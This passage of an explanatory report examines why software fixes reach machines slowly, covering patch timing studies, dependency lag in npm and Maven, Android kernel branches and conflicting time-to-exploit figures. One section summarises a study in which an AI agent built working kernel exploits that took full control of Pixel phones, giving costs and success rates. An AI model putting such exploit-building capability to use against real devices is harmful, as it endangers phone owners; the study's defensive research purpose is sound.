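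These numbers were calculated using the date each CVE's database record was last modified as a stand-in for the date of its patch. A record can change for many reasons unrelated to a patch. If a vendor disclosed and fixed a flaw on 12 May 2015, and a database editor added a link to the record on 12 May 2025, the method would give a delay of 3,653 days when the true delay was zero.

This also explains some of the paper's stranger results. Vendors whose records nobody edits would seem to patch within days, and critical flaws could look slower to patch than ordinary ones because editors return to their records more often. Recent flaws would look faster because there has been less time to edit their records. Sinterhauf and colleagues warn that the apparent improvement since 2022 may come from shorter observation, and that their figures leave out unpatched vulnerabilities. But in their own case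 study of Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, patches arrived within two days. The average of 1,732 days mostly measures how long people keep editing database records, so it is not a sound estimate of patching time.

The paper's other main result, which is based on better dates, is that the average time from reserving a CVE number to publishing the record fell from over 400 days in 2013 to about 33 in 2024. Administrators therefore hear about flaws sooner, even if they don't install the fixes any faster.

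### How many machines had the fix when exploits appeared

In *The Attack of the Clones*, Nappa, Johnson and colleagues (2015) measured how many machines are protected when attacks begin, which a median delay doesn't show. They used five years of data from 8.4 million computers, collected by the security company Symantec, and followed 1,593 vulnerabilities in ten popular programs, such as browsers, media players and document readers. For the typical vulnerability with a known exploit, at most 14% of vulnerable machines had the fix when the exploit came out.

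Browsers and document readers now update themselves far more reliably, so that number is out of date for them. But it is close to the 12.1% of cases that Qualys's customers had patched before a KEV listing in 2024–25. The match is partly coincidence, because the two studies cover different software and a KEV listing can come well after the first attack. Some attacks also use zero-days, which have no fix to install yet. Still, in both studies more than four-fifths of the machines were unpatched at about the time their owners most needed the fix.

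### Why installation takes so long

Staff can't patch software they don't know they have. Large organisations buy other companies, let departments install their own programs and forget about test servers. An old copy of a program can also remain after someone updates it. Nappa and colleagues showed that attackers could open outdated versions that users rarely ran but had never removed. In the latest year of Qualys's data, closed cases took an average of 36.5 days from KEV listing but 23.6 days from detection, which suggests that scanners often found a flaw well after CISA had listed it. Some of those late detections would have been on new machines set up with old software.

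Often one team finds the flaw and another runs the machine. A security analyst may see that a payroll server needs a fix but have no authority to restart it, and the person who set it up may have left. Qualys lists unclear ownership among the reasons some cases stay open for a year, along with old system designs and a lack of automated deployment.

Staff then have to test the fix, since an update can break other programs that rely on the old behaviour. For example, the supplier of a hospital's appointment system may have approved it to run only on certain versions of a database. If the hospital installs a newer version, the supplier may refuse to help when something goes wrong. Vendors often add to the testing by putting security fixes in the same release as new features.

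Many organisations also allow changes to important systems only during a maintenance window, such as one Sunday night a month. A fix that is ready the day after the window has to wait for the next window, even if it takes ten minutes to install. If the window is monthly, fixes that arrive at random times wait about 15 days on average.

Restarts are a major reason for these windows. A laptop can restart overnight and few people will notice, but restarting a site's only router cuts everyone off. The differences between products in Qualys's data fit this pattern. Laptops, desktops and the programs on them had median closing times below 14 days, even for vulnerabilities with more than 12 million cases. The median was 125 days for a flaw in Oracle's WebLogic application server, 116 for one in Veeam's backup software, and 232 for one in IOS XE, the operating system of many Cisco routers and switches.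 These figures come from 52 prominent vulnerabilities that Qualys picked because it knew when attackers had first used them, so they aren't a fair sample of all flaws.

The last machines can take far longer to fix than the typical one. For Spring4Shell, a 2022 flaw in a framework for building Java applications, the median closed case took 49 days, but slow cases raised the average to 266 days.

Unsupported equipment may never get a fix. After a manufacturer ends support for a firewall or a medical scanner, the owner usually has to replace it, isolate it or accept the risk. In February 2026, CISA directive BOD 26-02 ordered US federal agencies to find and remove edge devices that manufacturers no longer support.

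All of these steps take longer when there are more fixes to install. IT Brew's *By the numbers* reported that the median organisation in Verizon's data had 16 KEV vulnerabilities to patch in 2025, up from 11 the year before. Qualys's records grew much faster, from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years, partly because Qualys covered more of its customers' systems and the KEV catalogue was new at the start. Verizon's count is therefore a better guide to how much work one organisation has. In the latest year, Qualys's customers had 78% more cases to close than the year before and closed 68% more.

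Alex Pinto, lead author of Verizon's report, concluded that "'Patch faster' is not an argument anymore." According to IT Brew, Pinto said that organisations had reached the "speed of light" for patching and should limit what attackers can reach, for instance by segmenting their networks. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) uses the same phrase for a limit on any process that depends on human triage, change windows and approvals. The evidence is that Qualys's customers still had 58% to 64% of cases open a week after detection in each of the four years. Abbasi works for Qualys, which sells the automated remediation that Abbasi proposes as the solution.

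Despite the steady first week, organisations can move faster on a particular flaw. In Ogwilliam's summary of Tenable's data for Verizon's 2025 report, even the slowest industries took an average of only six or seven days to fix a flaw in FortiManager, a tool for managing Fortinet's network devices. For a flaw in FortiOS, the software on the devices themselves, the averages ran from 172 to 261 days. Fewer machines run FortiManager, which made the job smaller, but the example still suggests that organisations are limited mostly by how many urgent fixes they can handle at once. If so, a rise in the number of fixes would lead to longer delays even if each one were easy to install.

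None of these measurements covers the summer and autumn of 2026. Verizon's data predate the newest AI models, and Moody's used data from February. Poireault noted that Microsoft has since set records for the number of security updates in three consecutive monthly releases. Moody's warned that remediation times may have changed as well.

### Automatic updates and deadlines

Automatic updates avoid several of these delays, because the vendor sends the fix and nobody has to find the machine, open a ticket or choose a date. Nappa and colleagues found that programs with an automatic updater had significantly shorter median patching times. Qualys credits automated patching for the short median patching times on laptops and desktops. Neither finding comes from a controlled comparison, and vendors are more likely to automate updates for software that is already easy to update, such as a browser rather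 than a database server. Even with automatic updates, a downloaded fix can go unapplied for weeks if the user doesn't restart.

In November 2021, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 22-01, which created the KEV catalogue and ordered US federal civilian agencies to fix each listed vulnerability by a set date. The default was two weeks for vulnerabilities with CVE numbers from 2021 or later and six months for older ones. CISA could set a shorter deadline for a serious threat. The directive doesn't bind companies, though many use the catalogue to decide what to patch first.

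There is some evidence that the deadlines helped. In *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (2024), Bitsight found that federal agencies were 56% more likely than other organisations to meet them. Agencies also get scanning services and advice from CISA, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference. For organisations outside the government, the catalogue is only a warning, and its effect seems modest. In the latest year of Qualys's data, about a third of cases were still open four weeks after listing, twice the directive's usual deadline for new flaws.

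A deadline can change which fix staff install first, but it doesn't give them more hours or a spare router. If 16 urgent vulnerabilities come with deadlines, staff may meet those deadlines by putting off fixes for flaws that CISA hasn't listed yet. Neither Bitsight's comparison nor Qualys's curve can show whether this happens.

### The cost of haste

Administrators have good reasons to test updates before installing them. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers running its Falcon software, which watches for attacks. The file made Falcon read memory it should not have, which crashed the whole computer because Falcon runs deep inside the operating system. Many machines crashed again each time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the file affected 8.5 million computers, fewer than 1% of those running Windows, but they included machines at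 airlines, hospitals and banks.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. That helped computers that had not yet received it, but machines that couldn't start often couldn't download the correction. Technicians had to start many of them in a special mode and delete the file by hand, and some computers stayed down for days.

The CrowdStrike file contained new rules for detecting attacks rather than a security patch. The company sent such files to all customers at once, including those who had chosen to delay new versions of the program itself. A faulty patch could spread through an automatic updater in the same way, because any system that can protect millions of machines within an hour can also crash them that quickly.

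The usual compromise is a staged rollout, in which a vendor sends the update to a small group, checks for crashes and then continues. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the 8.5 million machines and stopped when they failed, about 85,000 would have crashed. But a one-day pause after the first 1% leaves the other 99% of machines vulnerable for an extra day. That matters little when the typical delay is several weeks, but it is serious if attackers are already using the flaw. After the outage, CrowdStrike adopted staged rollouts for these files and gave customers more control over when they receive them.

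### Blocking the attack without removing the flaw

When staff can't install a patch soon, they can often use a workaround, which blocks a known route of attack but leaves the flaw in the program. They might switch off the vulnerable feature, allow connections only from trusted machines, or add a filter that recognises and blocks the attack, which security companies call virtual patching. The advice to keep DCMTK services on trusted networks was a workaround. Qualys recommends such measures for servers and network equipment, where a patch may have to wait months for a maintenance window.

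A workaround can take minutes and often needs no restart, so it can shorten the time an attacker has even if the patch is late. In its KEV entries, CISA commonly tells agencies to apply the vendor's mitigations, or to stop using the product if there are none. Workarounds also make patching figures harder to interpret, because a scanner that only checks version numbers will still report a server as vulnerable when a filter is blocking every known attack on it. Some of the cases in Qualys's curve may be safer than they look, but the data don't show how many.

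Workarounds also fail in ways that patches usually don't. A filter may miss an attack written slightly differently, and a later change to the network can expose the machine again even if the vulnerable program stays the same. In December 2021, after the discovery of Log4Shell, a flaw in the Java logging library Log4j, the library's developers suggested a setting that turned off the dangerous feature. Within days they learned that attackers could get around the setting in some configurations. Administrators who had relied on it then had to update the library.

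## Fixes that must pass through other software and devices

Many administrators who had to update Log4j in December 2021 had never chosen to install it. The library came inside web servers, games and business programs whose makers used it to write log files. Administrators had to wait for each maker to put the repaired library into a new version of its product before they could begin testing.

### How one program comes to contain another

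A dependency is outside software that a program needs in order to build or run. If a developer writes an online shop with a web framework, the framework is a direct dependency of the shop. The framework may use a library that reads image files. That library is a transitive dependency, and the developer may never have heard of it. A package manager, such as Maven for Java or npm for JavaScript, downloads both kinds of dependency from a public registry.

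A project file lists a program's direct dependencies, often with a range of acceptable versions, while a lock file records the exact version of every dependency, including the transitive ones, as Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025) explain in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*. A project pins a dependency when it accepts only one version of it. Pinning keeps builds the same from one day to the next, but it also keeps a vulnerable version in place until somebody changes the pinned version.

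Developers sometimes copy a library's files into their own project. The copy has no link to the original, so no package manager will update it, and a scanner that reads only project and lock files won't detect it. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (2026) identified 39 Python packages whose latest releases contained vulnerable copies of libraries written in other languages. For each one, the researchers wrote a short program that reached the vulnerable function by calling the package in the normal way.

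Firmware, the software that a manufacturer loads onto a device, is harder still to change piece by piece. A phone maker builds the kernel, the libraries and its own programs into one image, and the phone normally won't install an image from anyone else. The owner can't replace a single flawed library and has to wait for the maker's next image.

### An example with a delay at each link

Suppose an image library has a flaw in version 2.4.0. A web framework pins that version, and a company runs an online shop that another firm built with the framework.

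| Date | What happens | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The library's maintainers merge a fix | – |
| 5 March | They release version 2.4.1 | 4 |
| 20 April | The framework's maintainers release a version that uses 2.4.1 | 46 |
| 30 May | The shop's developers release a version with the new framework | 40 |
| 14 June | The company installs it | 15 |

The company gets the fix 105 days after the library's maintainers merged it, although each party in the chain took less than seven weeks. The company would record its own patching time as 15 days.

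The framework's 46 days delayed the shop because the framework's maintainers had pinned the library to an exact version. If they had accepted any version beginning with 2.4, the shop's developers could have updated their lock file on 5 March and got the fix at once. Many package managers also let developers override a framework's choice, but this may combine versions that nobody has tested together.

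Technical lag is the distance between the version in use and the newest one available, measured in time or in versions. If the shop runs version 2.4.0, released on 10 January, and the newest version, 2.5.0, came out on 20 April, then on 30 April the shop has a technical lag of 100 days, or two versions if there was one release in between. A program's lag doesn't always reflect its exposure to security flaws. Debian 13 carries an old version of DCMTK with the fix backported, and a program with no lag may have a flaw that nobody has found yet.

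### How long fixes take to spread between packages

*Lags in the Release, Adoption, and Propagation of npm Vulnerability Fixes* (Chinthanet, Kula and colleagues, 2019) found that a small fix can become a large job for software that uses outdated versions of its dependencies. Most npm packages have three-part version numbers. A change in the last part normally means a small repair, a change in the middle part means new features, and a change in the first part may break programs that use the package. The study covered 2,937 cases in which a package had fixed a flaw with a small repair release. Only 21% of the direct dependents got the fix by changing just the last part of the version number they used. Another 59% were further behind and had to change the middle or first part, and 20% dropped the dependency.

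Even projects that update promptly have to accept unrelated changes along with a fix. The median fix was 10 lines long, but the median release containing one changed 219 lines.

Chinthanet and colleagues, whose revised paper uses data up to August 2020, also timed each link in the dependency chain. When the fix was on a package's newest branch, direct dependents took a median of 164 days to adopt it, and the packages that depended on them took another 157 days. A package two links from the fix might therefore wait more than ten months, though adding medians gives only a rough estimate.

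*Tracing Vulnerabilities in Maven* (Yang-Smith and Abdellatif, 2025) combined an August 2024 snapshot of the Maven registry of Java packages with records of 3,362 CVEs. Maintainers had released a fix before disclosure for 81.6% of the CVEs. The study also followed about 74,000 cases in which another package depended directly on a vulnerable one. In 32.6% of these cases, the dependent package adopted the fix before disclosure. In 62.9%, the fix was released before disclosure but the dependent package adopted it afterwards, and adoption took a median of 151 days. In the other 4.5%, the fix was released after disclosure, and adoption took a median of 249 days.

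It is unclear what these medians measure. The paper describes them as the time between "the earliest patch date" and "the latest affected date". That could mean the time from the library's fix to the dependent package's last vulnerable release, or from the package's last vulnerable release to its first repaired one. Neither is the full time from the library's fix to the package's adoption of it.

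In *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation*, Hasan, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured the delay more clearly, from the release of the fixed version to when a downstream project changed its code to use it. They followed 832 CVEs in Maven packages and found 44,450 pairings of a CVE with a project that depended on the vulnerable code. Nine of the CVEs accounted for 38.6% of the pairings. The researchers had adoption dates for only 1,677 pairings (3.8%), which had a median delay of 85.6 days.

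Among the 593 CVEs with complete dates, 82% had a fixed release before the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) listed them, but 85.3% of the adoptions came after the listing. For the other 18% of CVEs, downstream developers had no fixed release to adopt at first. Severe flaws did not get releases faster, and in most groups of high-severity flaws, the median wait for a release was about eight weeks.

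Most of the downstream delay came before anybody proposed the update. Hasan and colleagues looked for the pull request (a proposed change that waits for a maintainer's approval) or issue that went with each adoption. In the most common pattern, developers opened it a median of 105 days after disclosure and made the change the same day. In the next most common, they opened it after 57.5 days and took six more to make the change. Review therefore added little to the delay, unlike upstream, where maintainers struggle to get through reports. Of 171 requests and issues the researchers sampled, only 12 mentioned the vulnerability, so most projects seem to have received the fix through routine updates rather than in response to the flaw.

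A tool that opens the pull request automatically should therefore help a lot. Dependabot, GitHub's updating tool, offers version updates, which propose new releases of a dependency whether or not they fix a flaw, and security updates, which propose a new version only to replace one with a known vulnerability. Only 8.5% of the adoptions had version updates switched on, and their median delay was 10.4 days. The median was 73.2 days where the researchers saw signs of security updates only, and 110.6 days where they saw no sign of Dependabot. Projects that configure version updates may be better maintained in other ways, so the tool probably doesn't account for the whole difference.

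Developers reacted faster to Log4Shell, which had worldwide publicity. *Mining for Lags in Updating Critical Security Threats* (Tanaka, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) measured how long Maven packages took to move to Log4j 2.17.0 or later after its release on 17 December 2021. Of the 2,210 packages that updated, 72.67% did so within three months and 95.07% within a year. Packages that made the change in a patch release took a median of 10 days, compared with 109 days for those that made it in a major release.

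The 95% is a share of the packages that eventually updated. The study started with 10,650 packages that used Log4j at some point and kept only those that moved from a version below 2.17.0 to 2.17.0 or later, so packages still on an old version when the data ended are excluded. However, the definition of a repair is strict. A package that stopped at version 2.16.0 counts as not updated, even though Log4j's developers had switched off the dangerous feature by default in that version, a few days before 2.17.0.

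| Study | Cases | Clock | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinthanet and colleagues | npm packages, to August 2020 | One link of the chain at a time | Median of 164 days at the first link, for fixes on the newest branch |
| Yang-Smith and Abdellatif | Direct dependents in Maven, to August 2024 | Unclear | Median of 151 days, or 249 if disclosure came before the fix |
| Hasan and colleagues | 1,677 adoptions in Maven projects | Fixed release to the change in the downstream code | Median of 85.6 days |
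| Tanaka and colleagues | 2,210 Maven packages that left old Log4j versions | Release of 2.17.0 to the package's first release with it | 72.67% within three months |

All four results leave out packages that never adopted the fix. These packages are censored observations, like the unpatched machines in a company's scan, and including them would make every delay in the table longer.

### Whether the vulnerable code ever runs

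A project that depends on a vulnerable version of a library may still be safe. For example, if the flaw is in a function that reads TIFF images, an attacker may have no way to trigger it in an online shop that accepts only JPEGs. Security researchers call a vulnerable function reachable if some path through the program leads to it.

Most scanners don't check whether a program calls the vulnerable code in its components. They compare the program's list of components with a database of vulnerable versions and report every match. Zhou and colleagues studied 2,414 open-source projects and checked a subset of the alerts by hand. In that subset, 92.0% were false alarms, mainly because the program never called the vulnerable code. Tracing which functions call which others removed 61.9% of the false alarms.

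Of 1,000 such alerts, 80 would be real and 920 false. Tracing the calls would remove about 570 of the false alerts and leave 350. Even if it removed no real ones, only about one in five of the remaining alerts would be real. A developer who has learned to ignore alerts from a scanner like this has some reason to do so.

The same problem affects the Maven figures. Hasan and colleagues counted a project as exposed if it depended on a vulnerable version, and many of their 44,450 pairings may have involved vulnerable code that never ran. Their delays measure how slowly fixes spread, not how long attackers could exploit the flaws.

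Reachability analysis can also miss vulnerable code that a program can run. Some programs choose which function to call only while they are running, and a tool that just reads the source code can't always follow those calls. *When Static Reachability Says No* (2026) describes two earlier studies with a tool called Eclipse Steady, in which researchers found 7.9% and 11.7% of the cases with reachable vulnerable code only by both reading the code and running it. It also describes an earlier study of the medical-records system OpenMRS, in which, for 11 alerts, the project's own tests ran vulnerable code in a dependency that the analysis had judged unused.

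A "not reachable" verdict therefore justifies dealing with another alert first, but it is a weak reason to leave the old version in place for years, because the next release of the shop might accept TIFFs.

### Alerts depend on reviewed advisories

GitHub sends Dependabot alerts once it has reviewed an advisory. A reviewer confirms that the advisory is valid and matches it to the right package and versions. In *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) found that GitHub had reviewed 23,563 of the 288,604 advisories in its database by August 2025, or 8.2%. Many of the rest are not awaiting review, because they concern software outside the registries that GitHub covers.

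The delay depends heavily on where an advisory comes from. For advisories since June 2022, the median time from the release of the fixed version to the end of GitHub's review was two days if the project had published the advisory on GitHub, and 28 days if it came from the NVD. A quarter of the NVD advisories took more than 127 days. The review itself took a median of less than a day in both groups, so most of the extra time seems to have passed before the advisories reached GitHub.

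Segal and colleagues also built a simple model of the average time from fix to review:

T = 1/(μ₁ − λ) + p/μ₂

Here λ is the number of advisories that arrive each day, and μ₁ is the number GitHub can review each day. p is the share that goes through the NVD first, and 1/μ₂ is the average number of days this adds. The researchers estimated λ at 3.413, μ₁ at 3.433, p at 0.474 and μ₂ at 0.006. The first term comes to 50 days and the second to 79, for an average of 129. If only 10% of advisories went through the NVD first, the average would fall to about 67 days.

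The first term is very sensitive to volume. If arrivals rose by 1%, λ would exceed μ₁ and the queue would grow without limit. Something similar happened in 2026, when GitHub's reviews fell weeks behind. But the model probably exaggerates how close GitHub was to its limit in 2025, because the researchers fitted it to averages that a few very long waits had inflated. In the model, advisories that skip the NVD take a median of 35 days, while the real median for those that projects published on GitHub was two days.

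### Waiting on purpose

Fast updating is also risky, because a new release may be malicious. In September 2025, an attacker tricked one npm maintainer into giving up a password and published altered versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages, which together have more than two billion downloads a week. The altered code changed cryptocurrency addresses in the user's browser to send payments to the attacker. According to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*, npm removed the versions after roughly two hours, but an automatic updating tool can propose a new release within minutes.

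One defence against malicious releases is to wait before adopting new versions. According to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026), since July Dependabot has waited until a release is at least three days old before proposing it as a version update. Projects can change the waiting period or turn it off. GitHub chose three days partly on the basis of a review of 21 well-known attacks between 2018 and 2026, and concluded that waiting could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious releases. It acknowledged that waiting does little against a backdoor that stays dormant for months, sabotage by a maintainer or a compromised build system.

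If everyone waited to install new releases, fewer people would run a malicious one and notice the damage. GitHub expects maintainers, researchers and automated scanners to find it during the wait instead. That seems reasonable for crude attacks on popular packages, which many people watch, but less so for attacks on obscure packages.

Before GitHub changed the default, few projects had chosen to wait. In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects had set a waiting period by the end of April, most commonly seven days. A few projects exempted some packages, including cryptographic libraries whose fixes they wanted quickly.

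Dependabot holds new releases back for three days, but its security updates skip the wait. It can identify a release as a security fix only from an advisory that GitHub has reviewed. Until then, the fix is subject to the same three-day wait as any other new version, so the claim in GitHub's announcement that "critical fixes are never delayed" is too strong. Hasan and colleagues found that most fixed releases come out before the NVD lists the flaw, and many maintainers don't mention security in the fix itself.

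The added delay is small for most projects. Adding three days to the 10.4-day median for version updates gives 13.4 days, still far below the 110.6 days for projects without Dependabot. But the waits add up when a fix must pass through several projects in turn. If the framework, the shop and one more package between them each wait seven days, the fix arrives three weeks later. A project that keeps the default and publishes its own advisories promptly gets most of the protection against malicious releases while delaying few known fixes.

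### Linux fixes on Android phones

A fix to the Linux kernel first goes into Linux's long-term versions, then into Google's Android versions of the kernel, and finally into the manufacturer's firmware for each phone. Phone owners can't choose a faster route, because the fix has to come in that firmware. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian measured the delays on this route and tested whether AI could build working attacks in the meantime.

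The delay comes largely from how Google divides the kernel into branches. A parent branch, such as android15-6.6, receives fixes from Linux for years. Google regularly splits off dated release branches, such as android15-6.6-2026-04, which then get only selected fixes. Each phone runs one of these dated branches, so it can receive kernel updates and still lack a fix that has been in the parent branch for months. To deliver that fix, Google has to add it to the phone's branch or move the phone to a newer one.

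A dated branch with the fix for CVE-2026-31648 was available on 1 July 2026, but the Pixel 10 was still on an older branch without the fix on 15 September. In those 76 days, Google released three firmware versions for the phone, two of which updated the kernel. An owner who installed every update on the day it came out would still have been vulnerable.

Shehada and Qian tracked 17 flaws through 197 dated branches and into the firmware of the Pixel 9 and Pixel 10. In the 201 pairings of a flaw and a branch where they could time a repair, the fix took a median of 21.5 days to reach the branch. Another 196 pairings had no repair, 114 of them on branches that Google had stopped supporting. Including the unrepaired pairings raises the median to at least 71.4 days. In four of the eight phone pairings behind the 181-day median, the phone got the fix because Google moved it to another branch, and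 the old branch remained unrepaired.

The 17 flaws were those for which an AI agent had built a working attack. The researchers began with 10,301 Linux kernel CVEs from January 2024 to September 2026 and used automatic filters and a language model to narrow them to 152 that might matter on Android. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, then tried to trigger each flaw from an ordinary app on a virtual phone, and succeeded with 38. For 17 of these, it also built an app that took full control of the phone. A separate program confirmed each result on a fresh virtual phone that the agent could not access.

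The successful attacks took a median of 14.3 hours of the agent's working time and $321 in model fees. Including failures, the whole project cost $28,770, or $1,692 for each working attack, which is still cheap compared with a specialist's time. The agent failed in 21 of the 38 cases, 16 of them because it reached its $1,250 spending limit, so a larger budget would probably have produced more attacks.

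The attacks had a median success rate of 90% over ten trials each. The agent then adapted nine of them to real Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones and succeeded in 12 of 14 trials. Adapting an attack to a newer version of the same kernel branch cost a median of $11.59, so an attacker pays most of the cost only once. The attacker still has to get the malicious app onto the victim's phone, and these flaws don't help with that.

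Google and other phone makers may not have known which fixes were urgent. Only three of the 17 flaws had appeared in Android's monthly security bulletins when Shehada and Qian finished. Publicity may speed up repairs, though there are too few cases to be confident. Three of the eight repaired pairings involved widely publicised flaws, and their fixes reached the phones a median of 96 days after they were available in Android's kernel, compared with 161 days for the other five. GhostLock was one of the publicised flaws, but Google still released repaired Pixel firmware 62 days after somebody had published a guide to exploiting it on Android.

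The researchers point out that defenders could use the same tools. The screening that reduced 10,301 CVEs to 152 cost $1,164 in model fees, which any phone maker could afford every month. A phone maker that did this would learn much sooner which fixes mattered, but would still have to get them into the branch that each phone runs.

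## How soon attackers use known vulnerabilities

A phone that goes six months without a fix is in danger only if somebody attacks the flaw in that time. Security companies use a figure called time-to-exploit to measure how soon attacks begin. Recent values include -7, 5, 44, 80 and 272 days. They could all be right, because the companies measure the time between different events and count different flaws.

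### How companies calculate time-to-exploit

Time-to-exploit is the time from a stated starting event to the first known exploitation of a flaw. It is negative if exploitation came first. Suppose a vendor releases a patch on 3 March and publishes the CVE on 13 March. A researcher posts demonstration code on 14 March, the first known attack comes on 15 March, and CISA adds the flaw to its KEV catalogue on 22 March. The time-to-exploit is 12 days from the patch, 2 days from the CVE's publication and minus 7 days from the KEV listing. Some companies instead measure the time to a different event, such as the release of demonstration code (1 day after the CVE's publication in this example) or the KEV listing (9 days after).

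These numbers can change long afterwards. If an investigator finds in old logs that somebody used the flaw on 24 February, the time-to-exploit, measured from the patch, becomes minus 7 days, and the flaw turns out to have been a zero-day.

The mean and median can also differ. Suppose attackers first used five flaws 60 days before the patch, 30 days before it, and 5, 10 and 40 days after it. The mean is 7 days before the patch, and the median is 5 days after it. An administrator who installed each patch within four days would have been ahead of the first known attack on the three flaws used only after the patch. If it later emerged that attackers had started using the first flaw 160 days before the patch, the mean would move to 27 days before the patch, although nothing had changed for the other four.

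### Minus seven days, 44 days and 10 hours

The best-known negative figure comes from Mandiant, Google's incident-response company. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that the mean time to exploit fell to minus seven days in 2025, meaning that exploitation began an average of seven days before the patch was released. Google's figures were 63 days for 2018 and minus one day for 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

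Zero-days lower this mean and n-days raise it, so it can fall because attackers use more zero-days, use them for longer before the vendor releases a patch, or exploit n-days sooner. Only the last change gives administrators less time to install a patch, and the mean alone can't show how much of a fall is due to it.

Mandiant's *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024) covers 138 flaws disclosed in 2023 that attackers had used, of which 97 were zero-days and 41 were n-days. The mean time to exploit that year was five days, but among the n-days alone, attackers had used 12% within a day, 29% within a week and 56% within a month (CPO Magazine, *Mandiant*). An administrator who always patched within a week would have beaten the first known attack on about 29 of the 41. Attackers are probably faster now, but patching is still useful even with a mean of minus seven days.

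Patches can still help after a zero-day attack, because more attackers usually exploit the flaw later. In 2025, at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint Server before the patch, and three more did so afterwards, Help Net Security reported. A company that patched at once was protected from the three later groups.

Other websites credit M-Trends 2026 with figures that measure something else. Claw Times, a news site, gives the report's time-to-exploit as 44 days, and Foxxelabs' *From Zero-Day to Exploit in 10 Hours* gives a median of 10 hours. Neither number appears in Kutscher's announcement or in the executive edition of Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026).

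Flashpoint's *N-Day Vulnerability Trends* puts the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its first observed exploitation at 44 days in 2025, down from 745 days in 2020. Mandiant, another security company, also published a 44-day average, but for early 2021, according to prog.world's *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks*.

The fall in Flashpoint's average from 745 days to 44 may be largely an illusion. The company doesn't say whether it groups flaws by the year of disclosure or the year of exploitation. If it uses the year of disclosure, the averages for recent years leave out exploitation that hasn't happened yet. For example, if attackers exploited half of each year's flaws after 10 days and the other half after 1,000, flaws from 2020 would average 505 days. Flaws from 2025 would average only 10 days in early 2026, because none of the slower half would have been exploited yet. Flashpoint's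 average falls every year, which is consistent with this effect, though attackers may have become faster as well.

The 10-hour figure probably comes from Zero Day Clock, a public dashboard, or a similar source. Foxxelabs describes it as the median time from disclosure to the first working exploit. Zero Day Clock measures roughly the same interval, from a CVE's publication in the National Vulnerability Database to the earliest exploit in any of its sources, which include demonstration code on GitHub. The measured interval therefore often ends when a researcher publishes code, even if nobody has been attacked. As AI makes such code easier to write, the median could fall even if attacks came no sooner. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, the dashboard's yearly median fell from 771 days in 2018 to 84 in 2021, but this comparison may have the same problem as Flashpoint's.

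### From publication to the KEV catalogue

*2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026), from the security company Rapid7, gives a median of 5.0 days from a CVE's publication to its entry in CISA's KEV catalogue, down from 8.5 days a year earlier. The mean fell from 61.0 days to 28.5. Both measures cover only high- and critical-severity flaws. Attackers were probably faster than this, and part of the fall may only reflect quicker listing by CISA.

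Heaton (2026), of a small British consultancy, measured the same interval in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* and got a median of 272 days, with 46.9% of the flaws taking more than a year. Heaton used all 1,656 entries in the catalogue, whatever their severity or age. CISA started the catalogue in November 2021 and included many flaws that attackers had used for years. A flaw published in November 2017 and listed when the catalogue opened counts as four years, even if attackers used it in the first week. Rapid7 seems to have counted only recently disclosed flaws, which leaves out those listed long after disclosure.

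Rapid7's median is the better guide to how soon attackers may start using a severe new flaw, if they use it at all. Heaton's result is a reason not to ignore old flaws, though it overstates how long attackers waited.

### The first half of 2026

VulnCheck keeps a larger catalogue than CISA's and looks for the earliest evidence of exploitation instead of using the listing date. Its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers 495 flaws of any age that the company added to the catalogue in the first half of the year.

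| Time from CVE publication to first evidence of exploitation | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None, or exploitation came first | 116 | 23.4% |
| 1–31 days | 75 | 15.2% |
| 32–365 days | 156 | 31.5% |
| 1–2 years | 56 | 11.3% |
| 2–4 years | 37 | 7.5% |
| More than 4 years | 55 | 11.1% |

The first row isn't a count of zero-days, because attackers sometimes use a flaw after the vendor announces it but before anyone publishes the CVE, as Garrity explained in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*.

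The median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80, which VulnCheck takes as a sign that attackers are getting faster. But the median could have fallen simply because attackers started exploiting fewer very old flaws. The share in the first row also fell, from about 29%. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that attackers used roughly 200 new CVEs within 31 days of publication, about as many as in the comparable periods of 2024 and 2025. The number of published CVEs rose by 45% from the previous six months, so a new CVE was less likely than before to be exploited in its first month.

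The main figures differ in almost every part of their definition:

| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Flaws | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Patch release | First known exploitation | Zero-days and n-days, 2025 | Mean of −7 days |
| Flashpoint | Disclosure | First observed exploitation | Exploited flaws, 2025 | Mean of 44 days |
| Rapid7 | CVE publication | CISA KEV listing | High and critical severity, apparently recent | Median of 5.0 days |
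| Heaton | CVE publication | CISA KEV listing | The whole catalogue | Median of 272 days |
| VulnCheck | CVE publication | Earliest evidence of exploitation | Additions in the first half of 2026, any age | Median of 80 days |

### Google's count for January to August

Google found a clearer increase. It counted 141 vulnerabilities disclosed between January and August 2026 that attackers had already used, compared with 127 for all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, in *Google*). That is almost 18 a month, up from fewer than 11. *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) attributes the increase to rapid use of high-risk n-days "rather than a flood of new zero-days".

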